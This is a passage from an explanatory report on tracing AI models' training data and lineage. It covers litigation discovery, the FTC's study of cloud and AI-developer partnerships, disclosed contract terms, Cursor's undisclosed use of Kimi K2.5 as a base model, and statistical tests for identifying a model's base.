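The ruling may not be final. ROSS had until November 3 to seek a rehearing (PayAuthors, *Third Circuit gives ROSS Intelligence until Nov. 3 to seek rehearing*, 2026), and it reportedly also planned to ask the Supreme Court to review the case (PayAuthors, *ROSS Intelligence reportedly plans to ask the Supreme Court to review*, 2026).

An auditor's access to the same license can depend on where someone sues. Suppose a rival newspaper claimed that Larkfield had trained Heron on the rival's articles, and asked to see Larkfield's license with the newspaper group. A California judge who followed Chhabria could refuse, while a New York judge could find the price directly relevant. The ROSS decision strengthens the rival's argument in Delaware but does not automatically entitle it to see the license.

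### A complete copy of Midjourney's training data

In the *Disney v. Midjourney Joint Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), Disney, Universal, Warner Bros. and other studios claim that Midjourney copied their works to train and fine-tune its models. The training datasets are relevant to that claim, so the parties had to agree on how the studios would examine them.

The authors suing OpenAI had faced the same problem two years earlier. In September 2024 they agreed to inspect OpenAI's training data on the company's premises, under rules like those lawyers use for secret source code. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *After Disney sues Midjourney, Sarah Andersen seeks all datasets used by Midjourney* (2025) notes that the authors in *Bartz v. Anthropic* also had to view the datasets at Anthropic.

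The Midjourney plan took a different approach. The two sides agreed on it, and Magistrate Judge A. Joel Richlin approved it on September 29, 2026. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) sets out its terms.

| Step | OpenAI authors' cases (2024) | Midjourney (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Place the data | On a computer without internet access, in a secure room at OpenAI's San Francisco office | In Google Cloud storage controlled by the studios' outside lawyers and experts |
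| Admit the inspectors | They sign an NDA and a visitor log, show identification, and bring no phones, computers or cameras | They work in their own storage, isolated from Midjourney |
| Examine the data | During visits, on OpenAI's equipment | At any time, without going through Midjourney |
| Take material away | Notes only, with no training data copied into them | They already hold a complete copy |

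Midjourney must first identify every place where it stores the image and video datasets used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model. It must then confirm in writing that these places hold all of the data. Next, it must transfer a complete copy, including captions, metadata and any embedding vectors it has kept. An embedding vector is a list of numbers that represents an image's content, and experts can compare vectors to find similar pictures quickly.

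Midjourney must also provide a manifest and a declaration in which a named person states, under penalty of perjury, that Midjourney excluded nothing. The studios can question that person under oath. This matters because inspectors can search only what a company gives them. If Midjourney licensed some of its data, a supplier's confidentiality clause would apparently not excuse leaving it out, since the declaration allows no exclusions.

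Having their own copy also lets the studios keep their analysis off machines the developer controls, where it could be erased. In November 2024, lawyers for The New York Times told a court that OpenAI engineers had erased search results from a virtual machine where the newspaper's experts were examining training data. The lawyers did not allege that the erasure was deliberate. OpenAI blamed a configuration change that the plaintiffs had requested, and said there was no reason to think any files had been lost.

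Midjourney may have given up so much partly because it had invoked Rule 33(d) in November 2025. That rule lets a party answer a written question by producing records and leaving the other side to find the answer in them, but the other side must have a reasonable opportunity to "examine and audit" the records and to make copies. A room where nobody may copy anything would fit that requirement badly. Midjourney had also produced training data before, in a separate case brought by artists. By January 2026 it reported that it had substantially finished producing the relevant data in that case, partly on hard drives, according to the *Andersen v. Stability AI Joint Case Management Statement* (2026).

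A complete copy is particularly useful for finding rare material. Suppose a film accounts for 1,000 images in a dataset of one billion. An expert who examined 385 random images would have about one chance in 2,600 of seeing any from the film, whereas a search of the whole dataset could find all 1,000.

The number 385 comes from another protocol in the same case, which covers the images that Midjourney's users generate. *Disney v. Midjourney when the gen AI output is the evidence*, published by ACEDS, an association of discovery specialists, explains that Midjourney groups its users' requests by the characters they mention and provides a sample of 385 requests for each group. This gives a margin of error of about five percentage points at 95% confidence (1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 384.2, rounded up). A sample of that size can show how often requests for a character produce an infringing image,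 but not whether a particular film was absent from the training data.

Even the complete copy covers only versions 4 to 8, so it will not show the studios what went into the first three. It also cannot include files Midjourney has deleted, and the files alone may not show how the company filtered them. In December 2025, the plaintiffs in the artists' case complained that Midjourney had answered a question about its training process with general descriptions of filters it "typically applies".

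### What the public learned and what stayed sealed

The ROSS opinion describes one system's training data in more detail than most developers publish. Montgomery-Reeves writes that ROSS hired LegalEase, which wrote about 25,000 training memos with the help of a subcontractor, Morae Global. Each memo asked a legal question and rated passages from judicial opinions as great, good, topical or irrelevant answers. The drafters took many of the questions from Westlaw headnotes. The copying therefore happened at ROSS's suppliers, so an audit of ROSS's own staff might have missed it.

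*Kadrey* revealed Meta's licensing decisions as well as its data. Meta discussed spending up to $100 million on licenses for books, but used unlicensed copies after negotiations stalled in spring 2023, according to Publishers Weekly's *Meta wins AI copyright case but judge writes roadmap for authors revenge*. Meta tried to keep parts of the court record about pirated books sealed. Chhabria refused, finding that the company wanted to avoid bad publicity rather than protect information that competitors could use.

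Hixson's September order denied the plaintiffs other developers' records but revealed a little about those developers. PayAuthors reports that OpenAI described its use of shadow libraries (online collections of pirated books) as very limited and years in the past. Anthropic said that only early research models, and no publicly available Claude model, had trained on text from the collections at issue in *Bartz*. Both statements come from the companies themselves, and the order left the plaintiffs unable to check them with these subpoenas.

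The public knows that Fox licenses multimedia content to Meta, but not the price or the terms. It also cannot examine Midjourney's data, because the copy is part of a private exchange between the parties. If the studios' experts find something important, outsiders will probably learn of it only if a lawyer includes it in a public filing.

Even the plaintiffs may not get complete information about the training data. In October 2025, four months after Chhabria's fair use ruling, Meta told the *Kadrey* plaintiffs about new evidence of torrenting from the shadow libraries Anna's Archive and Library Genesis, according to the *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding the Case Management Schedule* (2025). In another copyright dispute, Meta identified only nine magazine issues, spanning 17 years, as training data. A judge told Meta's lawyer that this seemed "rather fanciful", according to Law360's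 *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

An incomplete answer about training data can be honest. In May 2026 Meta told the publisher Entrepreneur Media that it was still investigating whether it could identify the publisher's works in its training datasets, according to the *Entrepreneur Media v. Meta Joint Case Management Statement* (2026). A company that recorded only the name of a large collection, not the works inside it, may have to search the files as an outsider would.

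### Who can afford it, and what a settlement closes

Entrepreneur Media had by then received 50,015 documents and terabytes of data, and could review Meta's source code under the protective order. Reviewing that much material means paying lawyers and technical experts. The studios and Midjourney are splitting the cost of transferring and storing the data in their case. If that data filled one petabyte, or a million gigabytes, storage alone would cost about $20,000 a month at a typical cloud price of two cents per gigabyte, which Disney could afford far more easily than an illustrator could.

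Authors and artists can share these costs by suing as a group, often with lawyers who are paid only if they win. Later plaintiffs can also benefit from earlier lawsuits. For example, some of the material Meta gave Entrepreneur Media was material it had already produced in *Kadrey*. But a safety researcher who owns none of the copied works has no copyright claim, however much money is available.

Litigation is also slow. Thomson Reuters sued ROSS in 2020, and ROSS was defunct by the time the Third Circuit rejected its appeal in 2026. A developer can release and retire several generations of models in six years, so the records that emerge may describe models no longer in use.

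Many lawsuits settle before a trial can test the evidence in public. Anthropic settled *Bartz* for $1.5 billion, and Mills reports that the court approved the settlement in July 2026. The agreement produced a list of roughly 480,000 books that authors could search to learn whether Anthropic had downloaded their work. The list is a rare public record of provenance, but it does not show which books went into which model. Anthropic also agreed to destroy the downloaded files, subject to its legal duties to preserve evidence. This gives authors a remedy but would leave a future auditor with less to examine.

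The studios' case could end the same way. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Kronstadt order for Disney v. Midjourney to private mediation* (2025) reports that the court set an August 19, 2026 deadline for private settlement talks. The case was still active when Richlin approved the data transfer six weeks later. If the two sides settle, the studios' lawyers will probably have to delete their copy, as protective orders commonly require, and the public may never see the manifest.

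## The FTC study of partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers

The film studios could demand Midjourney's training data only because they had a copyright claim against it, but some regulators can demand confidential records without accusing anyone of breaking the law. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, used such a power to examine three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. In each, a cloud company, which rents out computing power, had invested billions of dollars in an AI developer, and the developer had in turn committed to spend billions on the investor's cloud services.

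The companies had announced these deals themselves, but FTC staff explain in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) that press releases and news reports left gaps. The staff were studying how the deals might affect competition, and they also found several ways the records behind one model could end up divided between two companies.

### What section 6(b) lets the FTC demand

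Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the FTC order a company to file reports or answer written questions about its business, conduct, practices, management and relations with other companies. A company that fails to file can face a penalty for each day of delay, and a court can order it to comply. Such an order would normally trigger the compelled-disclosure exception in a partnership contract, so Microsoft could give the FTC its agreement with OpenAI without breaching the contract.

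The FTC sent orders to all five companies, so its staff could compare both partners' accounts of the same deal. Each company had to produce its partnership agreements, including any side letters. These are separate agreements that add to or change the main contract, so an auditor who reads only the main contract can get the terms wrong. The orders also required documents showing how much influence each partner had over the other, and studies of the deal's competitive effects prepared for senior managers. They covered senior managers' documents since January 2022 on exclusivity, privileged access to products, and competition in chips, training data and models. The companies also had to hand over what they had told other governments investigating the same subjects.

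The companies supplied material through September 2024. The commissioners voted 5–0 to release the staff report, which came out on January 17, 2025.

The FTC did not request a dataset inventory or logs showing how a developer acquired its data. The staff could read a contract term that let one partner use the other's data, but they probably never saw a list of the files the partners shared. The FTC chose its questions to keep the study quick and narrow. The wording of section 6(b) seems broad enough to cover questions about training data, since acquiring data is part of an AI developer's business and practices.

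### Shared models, methods and engineers

More than one of the partnerships gave the cloud company access to some of the developer's core technology, which can include its models, training methods and source code. In some cases the cloud company could also test the technology or sell products based on it. One cloud company described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. Early in one partnership, the cloud company's list of possible collaborations included sharing "pretraining algorithmic insights", meaning lessons about the first and largest stage of training.

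A cloud company with rights like these could build its own model from the AI developer's weights. But the permission to do this might be in an investment or partnership agreement, so an auditor who asked only for model licenses could miss it. If the cloud company used only the developer's method, such as a way of filtering web pages, its files might describe the filter while the developer kept the records of the experiments that justified it.

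Employees can also carry information between companies. At least one partnership allowed employees to join the partner's teams, help develop products and spend most of their time on the partner's work. One company told the FTC that embedded employees were "the primary vehicle" for transferring information about intellectual property and technology. Another document described a desire for senior engineers and data scientists to help the partner train and fine-tune models.

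Suppose an engineer from Larkfield's cloud provider spent a year at Larkfield and decided which articles to remove from the newspaper archive before training. Larkfield would have the filtering code, but the engineer's reasons might exist only in memory or in messages on the cloud provider's systems. An auditor given access by Larkfield could read the code but still not learn why certain articles were missing. The engineer might need permission from both companies to explain.

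The partnerships also included plans to develop AI chips together. Amazon says Anthropic gives its chip designers at Annapurna Labs feedback from training Claude, which they use to design the next Trainium chips. Both companies could therefore hold detailed measurements of how a training run performed. A joint development agreement might make those measurements confidential to both, so that Anthropic would need Amazon's consent to show them to an auditor.

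Having records at two companies can also help an auditor. A cloud company that rents chips to a developer has its own billing and usage records, which an auditor could compare with the developer's account of a training run. Developers may also store training data with their cloud partner. That could preserve a copy at a second company, although the developer may have encrypted it and the contract may forbid the cloud company to look at it.

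### Training data moving in both directions

At least one cloud company had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. The company wrote that this distillation data "could both accelerate our development efforts" and help it judge what high-quality training data was worth. If it also started from the partner's weights, the two companies' models would share a base, and in the experiments on subliminal learning, hidden traits passed most readily between models with a shared base. A second cloud company was interested in getting its partner's data directly.

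Data could also move from the cloud companies to the developers. The cloud companies run search engines, advertising systems, office software and other services that collect large amounts of text, images and video, much of which outsiders cannot see. Some also operate web crawlers. According to the FTC staff, at least one developer sought or planned to seek training data from its partner's products. In a partly redacted passage that mentions customer data, one cloud company wrote that its partner would use data from the cloud company's services.

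These documents describe plans and intentions, so they do not prove that any particular model was trained on the data. If a transfer took place, the developer might know only that the files came from its partner. The cloud company would have the records of when it collected the data and what its users had agreed to. An auditor checking whether those users had consented to AI training would have to ask the cloud company, which did not make the model.

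### What the FTC could publish

The FTC Act allows the Commission to publish information it has collected when that serves the public interest, but requires it to protect trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The staff therefore combined findings, removed names and blacked out parts of quotations and footnotes. Some redactions cover only the partner's name, while others cover the substance of the sentence.

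Much of the report refers to "at least one" partnership, which could mean any one, any two or all three of them. Readers learn that an arrangement exists but not whether it applies to a particular model. After Amazon announced another $4 billion investment in Anthropic in November 2024, *AI Power Couple Recommits*, a newsletter article, asked whether the deal gave Amazon special access to Anthropic's models for distillation. The FTC's finding about model outputs showed that this was a good question, but readers still could not tell whether the cloud company was Amazon, Microsoft or Google.

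Some of the most specific statements in the FTC staff's report came from public sources. In a November 2023 interview, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company could continue OpenAI's work if OpenAI disappeared: "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data". Nadella did not specify which data, but he named both companies. The FTC staff generally could not name companies when they quoted internal documents.

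The FTC staff read the exact terms of the deals despite the partners' confidentiality clauses. The public could not read them, and the more direct reason was the FTC's own duty to protect the companies' secrets. The clauses may have contributed indirectly by supporting the companies' claims to secrecy. The redactions do not show which passages a contract covered and which a company preferred to keep private. In either case, the partners could have agreed to publish the terms themselves.

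The focus on competition also limited what the public learned. The staff examined whether access to data or technology might give a cloud company an advantage over its rivals, but did not trace where the data came from or check whether its creators had allowed its use. In a blog post released with the report, the staff listed questions for future work, including how access to large datasets, for example through licensing deals, had affected competition among developers. The FTC might have to collect the data licenses to answer that question. Even then, the confidentiality rules could leave the public with another anonymized summary.

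### The commissioners' partial dissents

Two Republican commissioners, Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson, supported releasing the report but objected to its fifth section, which discusses how the partnerships might affect competition and covers cloud companies' access to sensitive technical information. *FTC report on AI sector illuminates future enforcement*, a commentary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, quotes Ferguson's view that the study's narrow scope "should foreclose the drawing of broad conclusions about the AI industry". Ferguson considered the section speculative and advised readers to skip it or treat it with "tremendous skepticism".

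This criticism is reasonable when applied to the partnerships' future effects. The staff had documents from only five companies and cautioned that the findings might not apply to other partnerships. But the fifth section also contains factual evidence, such as one company's reference to the risk of a cloud company "cloning" its partner's research. The staff describe shared models, exchanged employees and plans for training data mostly in the fourth section, which neither commissioner's dissent covered. Those facts are useful to an auditor whether or not the partnerships harm competition.

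Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, valued the report for describing the partnerships in more detail than was previously available. She also suggested studying whether contracts between AI companies contain design requirements that change consumer products in ways that restrict free speech. Her concern was political censorship, but investigating it would involve determining how one company's contract had shaped another company's model. The FTC might need to examine instructions for filtering or fine-tuning, which its 2024 orders did not specifically request.

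### Microsoft's rights in OpenAI's models and methods

Microsoft and OpenAI have since published some of the terms that the FTC could not attribute to them. They announced a new agreement in October 2025 and amended it in April 2026. The table compares the terms in their joint statements, Microsoft (2025) and Microsoft (2026). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most work at least as well as people can, though definitions vary.

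| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights in OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights in confidential research methods | Until an expert panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
| Model architecture, weights, and code for fine-tuning and running models | Microsoft keeps its rights, which do not end with the research rights | Not mentioned separately |
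| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, regardless of technical progress, up to a total cap |

The 2025 agreement sets different dates for Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and its rights to the confidential methods used to develop them. If both sets of dates still apply, Microsoft could have rights to a model released in 2031 but not to the methods behind it. Microsoft might then be unable to tell an auditor how OpenAI had trained a model that Microsoft was selling.

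The companies define research methods to include models that OpenAI intends only for internal use or research. Suppose OpenAI used one of these internal models to write training text for a model it later released. Microsoft's rights in the internal model could expire up to two years before its rights in the released one, or earlier if the panel verified AGI before 2030. The released model's lineage would then include a model that Microsoft no longer had a right to use.

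The companies do not say where training datasets fit. Their list of the technology Microsoft keeps includes code for fine-tuning but does not mention datasets or code for the first stage of training. Records of how OpenAI selected and filtered its data could count as confidential methods, but this is unclear from the published summary. Microsoft could also have the right to use a technology without having copies of all the records behind it, or have copies it may use only for certain purposes.

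Under the 2025 agreement, if Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before anyone had declared that AGI existed, a limit on computing power would apply to the resulting models. To enforce the limit, the companies would need to track which Microsoft models drew on OpenAI's technology. They have described the limit only as significantly larger than the systems used to train leading models at the time, so an outsider cannot check compliance, even with a good estimate of how much computing power Microsoft used.

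It is unclear how much of this still applies after the April 2026 amendment. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm, concludes that OpenAI's payments no longer depend on AGI, but the companies did not say whether the research rights still do. The expert panel may still decide when those rights end, or the companies may have changed that condition without announcing it. The amendment also leaves OpenAI free to license its technology to others. SiliconANGLE (2026) points out that this could lead to new technology-sharing deals, which would give more companies rights in the same models.

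A lawsuit made an earlier version of the contract public. Elon Musk had sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and Microsoft, accusing OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission. The 36-page contract that Microsoft and OpenAI signed in 2019 became a trial exhibit, according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). The contract defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The FTC's orders had covered all the agreements behind the partnership, so its staff had probably read the same contract two years earlier but could not publish it.

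The case also revealed emails, slide decks and deposition transcripts. GeekWire examined more than 200 documents, many of them newly public. They came out because they were relevant to a dispute about OpenAI's mission, which had little to do with training data. The 2019 contract is also out of date, so an auditor could not rely on it to determine Microsoft's current rights.

### The contracts in Anthropic's stock market filing

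Anthropic's deals with Amazon and Google also became partly public through a securities filing. US securities rules require companies that sell shares to the public to file contracts that are important to investors. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), with 33 exhibits. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that the exhibits include financing agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google and the chip company Broadcom.

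Anthropic blacked out large parts of these agreements under an SEC rule that lets a company omit information that is not material to investors and that the company treats as private or confidential. The missing details include chip prices and the revenue targets Anthropic must meet to receive some of Google's money. Anthropic, not the FTC staff, chose what to redact, although the SEC can ask to see the full text.

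The filing is a poor source for provenance. Rijo's inventory covers financing, chip and office leases, pay and corporate governance, and lists no separate exhibit for a model license or a data-sharing agreement. The financing agreements could include terms about technology, but securities rules require disclosure for the benefit of investors. A term letting Amazon train on Claude's outputs might matter greatly to someone tracing the lineage of Amazon's models but be too small a part of Anthropic's business to require disclosure.

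Anthropic's IPO filing shows how much the partnerships have grown since the FTC collected its documents. The FTC staff cited public reports that Anthropic had committed at least $4 billion to Amazon's cloud services and $3 billion to Google's. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that by November 2026 its minimum commitments were $110.0 billion to Amazon and $121.3 billion to Google. Anthropic had also committed $44.9 billion to Microsoft, OpenAI's longtime partner, and Directions on Microsoft reports that Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. A regulator repeating the study would have to ask Microsoft and Amazon about both developers, and check whether either cloud company had combined what it learned from the two.

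## Cursor's Composer 2 and its undisclosed base model

In March 2026, the company behind the coding tool Cursor released Composer 2 without mentioning that another developer had made its base model. The public at least knew that OpenAI and Anthropic had cloud partners, even if it couldn't read most of the terms.

Cursor sells a code editor in which AI models write and change software. It launched its own model, Composer 2, on March 19 to keep pace with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Coding Startup Cursor Plans New Model to Rival Anthropic* (2026). The launch post, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2* (2026), credits the model's higher scores to the company's first run of continued pretraining, or training an existing model further on a large body of text or code. The post does not name the existing model, Kimi K2.5, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI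 had released publicly.

### How outsiders found the base model

Within hours of the launch, a developer who posts as Fynn found the base model's name. According to VentureBeat, Fynn sent Cursor's traffic through a debugging proxy, a program that records what an application sends to its servers. One request contained the model identifier "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". "rl" probably stands for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and "0317" looks like a date two days before the launch. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model, and soon did so again.

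Moonshot employee Yulun Du then reported that Composer 2's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, was identical to Kimi's, according to VibecodeHQ's *Cursor's Composer 2 Is Built on Kimi K2.5*. Several Moonshot employees wrote that Cursor had not come to them for a license but soon deleted their posts, according to deepakness's *Cursor dodged the huge bullet about Kimi K2.5*. The posts are weak evidence that Cursor broke any terms, because employees may not know about every contract their company has signed.

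Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, confirmed that Kimi K2.5 was the base. He said the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power spent on the final model, and Cursor's own training for the rest. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called it "a miss" not to have named Kimi in the launch post and promised to fix this for the next model, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026).

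On March 20, Moonshot congratulated Cursor from its official account and said that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through a platform run by Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". The programmer Willison (2026) reproduced the statement on his blog.

Cursor also named the base model that month in a detailed paper, the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). According to the report, the company compared possible base models on their coding knowledge, their ability to track a program's state, and how well they predicted Cursor's own code. It also considered how efficiently each would run.

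### The contracts between Moonshot, Fireworks and Cursor

Fireworks AI, which runs models on its own servers for other companies, says it supplied the computing infrastructure for Composer 2's reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Cursor's rights to Kimi K2.5 could therefore come from Moonshot's public license, from a private agreement passed through Fireworks, or from both.

| Agreement | What is public | What is not public |
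|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's license to everyone | The full text, including a duty to display the model's name in large commercial products | Nothing |
| Moonshot and Fireworks | Moonshot describes an "authorized commercial partnership" | Who signed it, and whether it changes the duty to display the name |
| Fireworks and Cursor | Robinson said Cursor believed it was following the license through its agreements with Fireworks | Any terms on naming or confidentiality |
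| Moonshot and Cursor | Moonshot employees wrote, then deleted, that Cursor had not asked for a license | Whether any direct contract exists |

Kimi K2.5's public license is the MIT license, a permissive software license, with one added condition. Commercial products that use the model or anything derived from it must "prominently display 'Kimi K2.5'" on their user interface if they have more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. A Hacker News commenter quoted the condition when Moonshot released the model, and Moonshot's license file for a sister model on Hugging Face has the same condition with the name "Kimi K2".

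Cursor was almost certainly below the first threshold, since The Decoder puts its daily users at just over a million. It was well above the second, since Digital Applied (2026) estimates its annual recurring revenue at more than $1 billion, or at least $83 million a month. If only the public license applied, Cursor would probably have had to show its users the name "Kimi K2.5", and a sentence in a blog post would not have been enough.

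A separate agreement could remove that duty, because a copyright owner can offer the same work to different customers on different terms. Moonshot might have allowed Fireworks to supply the model to paying customers who did not want to display the name. Fireworks could not have waived the condition without Moonshot's permission. Moonshot's use of the word "authorized" suggests it was satisfied with the arrangement, but its statement does not mention the display condition.

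### Whether a contract required the silence

The public record does not show that a confidentiality clause prevented Cursor from naming Kimi. A waiver of the display condition would have let Cursor stay silent but would not have required it to. If a clause had prohibited disclosure, Cursor would have needed permission before Robinson confirmed the base model. Cursor could have obtained permission within hours, but Sanger would have had little reason to call the omission "a miss" if a contract had required it.

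Cursor's later conduct also suggests that it chose not to disclose Composer 2's base model. When it released Composer 2.5 in May, it began the announcement by stating that the model used the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) as Composer 2, according to Digital Applied.

Journalists, rather than Cursor, have suggested plausible commercial reasons for the omission. According to The Decoder, the most likely reason is that naming Kimi would have meant admitting that Cursor could not build a leading model from scratch, the way Anthropic and OpenAI do. VentureBeat cites Cursor's valuation of nearly $30 billion as an AI research company and customers' concerns about Chinese suppliers.

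Cursor's contract with Fireworks, as it stood on March 19, would largely settle whether confidentiality terms explain Cursor's silence about its base model. It could explain the silence only if it barred Cursor from disclosing the model's identity. A clause that bound only Fireworks, such as a promise not to discuss its customers' projects, would have left Cursor free to name Kimi. An investigator would also need any direct contract between Cursor and Moonshot, and any dated waiver that allowed Cursor to confirm the base model. If none of these documents restricted Cursor, the silence was its own decision or an oversight.

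Knowing that Kimi was the base model would not give an auditor the full lineage of Composer 2.5. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic training tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2, but did not disclose which model generated them, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

### Identifiers, tokenizers and weights

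An auditor may want to know a model's base for safety reasons, because hidden traits pass most readily between models that share a base. A leaked identifier is the easiest clue to obtain, but it is only a label the developer chose. Fynn pointed out that Cursor could have renamed the model before launch.

A tokenizer is harder to disguise. A model learns its parameters for a particular set of tokens, so a developer that continues training it usually keeps the same set. An outsider can send the model unusual words, code and text in several languages, and compare its token counts with those of another tokenizer. The comparison must cover many exact strings. Cursor's launch post says Composer's tokens are similar in size to those of OpenAI's GPT models, so average token size would not have pointed to Kimi.

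A matching tokenizer does not prove that two models share a base, because a developer can copy another company's tokenizer and train new weights from scratch. A developer can also replace an existing model's tokenizer and retrain the model, so models with different tokenizers may still share a base.

An outsider who has both models' weights can compare them directly. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) describes a score that is close to 1 if one model descends from the other and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Versions of GPT-2 stored with less numerical precision scored 0.999. On the unaltered models in that test, several older methods also distinguished related from unrelated models perfectly. But *Who Built This Model?* (2026) warns that methods which reduce the weights to a few summary statistics can fail in many harder cases.

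Nobody outside Cursor and its partners could have used these methods on Composer 2, because Cursor offered the model as a service and did not release its weights. Outsiders could only question the model.

### A test based on shared mistakes

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) proposed an early test of this kind. The test gives a suspect model and its possible base model the same short, random pieces of text and counts how often both produce the same next token. It then checks whether they agree significantly more often than the suspect model does with a set of unrelated models. Across more than 600 models, 90–95% of the relationships the test identified were real, and it found 80–90% of the real ones.

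Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, use a model's mistakes instead. Most capable models give the right answer to an easy question, so agreement on right answers reveals little. A shared and unusual wrong answer is better evidence, just as two students who make the same odd mistake may have copied from the same source. Their test has five steps:

1. Choose a question format that reliably gets a readable answer from each model. Zhang and colleagues try six formats on 100 spare questions.
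2. Give the suspected base model 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a public test of knowledge. Ask each question four times, moving the options so that each one appears once under every letter.
3. Keep the questions on which the base model usually chooses the same wrong option, and discard those where an unrelated model makes the same mistake at least half the time.
4. Rank the remaining questions, favoring mistakes that the base model makes confidently and the unrelated model rarely makes. Keep the top 40.
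5. Ask the suspect model these 40 questions in all four orders, and count how many of its 160 answers match the base model's mistakes.

The score is A = m/160, where m is the number of matches. One illustration compared each model's overall choice on 40 selected questions. A version of Qwen-2.5-7B trained to follow instructions matched its base on 39, while an unrelated Qwen model matched on 10, the average expected from random guessing among four options. On 40 randomly chosen questions, the related model matched on 32 and the unrelated one on 21, so the choice of questions makes a large difference.

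Zhang and colleagues tested 770 pairs of models, of which 98 were related. With the cutoff set to wrongly flag 1% of the unrelated pairs, or about seven, the test detected 86 of the related pairs (87.8%). When they varied how the models ran, for example by adding instructions or letting the model look up documents, the test detected 93.5% of related pairs.

On the original 770 pairs, the method from Nikolić and colleagues detected only 19.4% at the same false alarm rate. Much of the difference came from formatting, because many comparisons gave the base model plain text but put the suspect model's questions in a chat format, which changed the next token. When both models received plain text, the best older method detected 81.6% and Stemma detected 89.8%.

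A 1% false alarm rate can still make matches unreliable in a wide search. Suppose an auditor compared Composer 2 with 100 possible bases, one of which was the real one. At Stemma's measured rates, the auditor could expect 0.88 correct matches and 0.99 false ones (99 × 0.01), so any single match would be slightly more likely to be wrong than right. Picking the candidate with the highest score would help, since the true parent had the highest similarity in 93% and 89% of cases in the two collections that Nikolić and colleagues tested.

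### What heavy further training does to the tests

Composer 2 would be a difficult case for these methods. Cursor first trained Kimi K2.5 on a large dataset of mostly code, then used reinforcement learning to adjust all its parameters. If Robinson's estimate is right, this took about three times as much computing power as training the base model. Nikolić and colleagues warn that extensive changes can make a derived model too different from its parent for their test to work. They expected such cases to be rare because the changes would cost nearly as much as training a new model from scratch, but Cursor appears to have spent more than that.

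The type of data matters as well as the amount. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that many existing tests mostly detect similar training data rather than shared lineage. Its experiment trained two unrelated base models on the same general web text, then trained each further on either children's stories or computer code. The code differed more from the original text than the stories did, and a shift that large could easily defeat the existing tests. Composer 2 went through the same kind of shift. The paper's method, which looks for biases left by a model's random starting parameters, reportedly still worked after such a shift.

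Stemma's accuracy on a model like Composer 2 is unknown. Zhang and colleagues tested it on models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, while Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion. Many of the related models in their tests had also undergone lighter changes than Composer 2 had, such as training a small set of added parameters or storing the weights with less precision.

A developer could also try to defeat the test by training its model to answer the questions differently, since they come from a public dataset. Zhang and colleagues suggest using private questions and advise against accusing a company based on the score alone.

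Stemma also requires the base model's probabilities for each answer. Anyone with enough computing power could get these for Kimi K2.5, because its weights are public. The fictional Heron's base model came from a private sale, so an outside auditor could not prepare the test without the seller's help, even after guessing who the seller was.

### Accusations of distillation against six Chinese companies

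Moonshot's own models became the subject of a larger lineage dispute in September 2026. The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of training their models on the outputs of American ones without permission. The agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) says the six companies extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges, beginning by late 2024. It describes this practice, known as distillation, as the core of the companies' strategy and says the Chinese government probably knew about it.

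According to the agencies, the companies evaded regional restrictions by sending requests through cloud providers, resellers and a gray market of proxy services called "transfer stations". Teams of developers also shared premium subscriptions. The agencies say Moonshot used outputs from OpenAI's GPT-4o to train Kimi K2 and outputs from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

Distillation is not illegal in itself. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, reports that OpenAI's terms restrict using its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and that Anthropic's terms restrict doing so without permission. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, US officials told Chinese regulators that some distillation could amount to intellectual property theft. A US official said the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard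 technique and was open to acting against theft, but made no concrete commitments.

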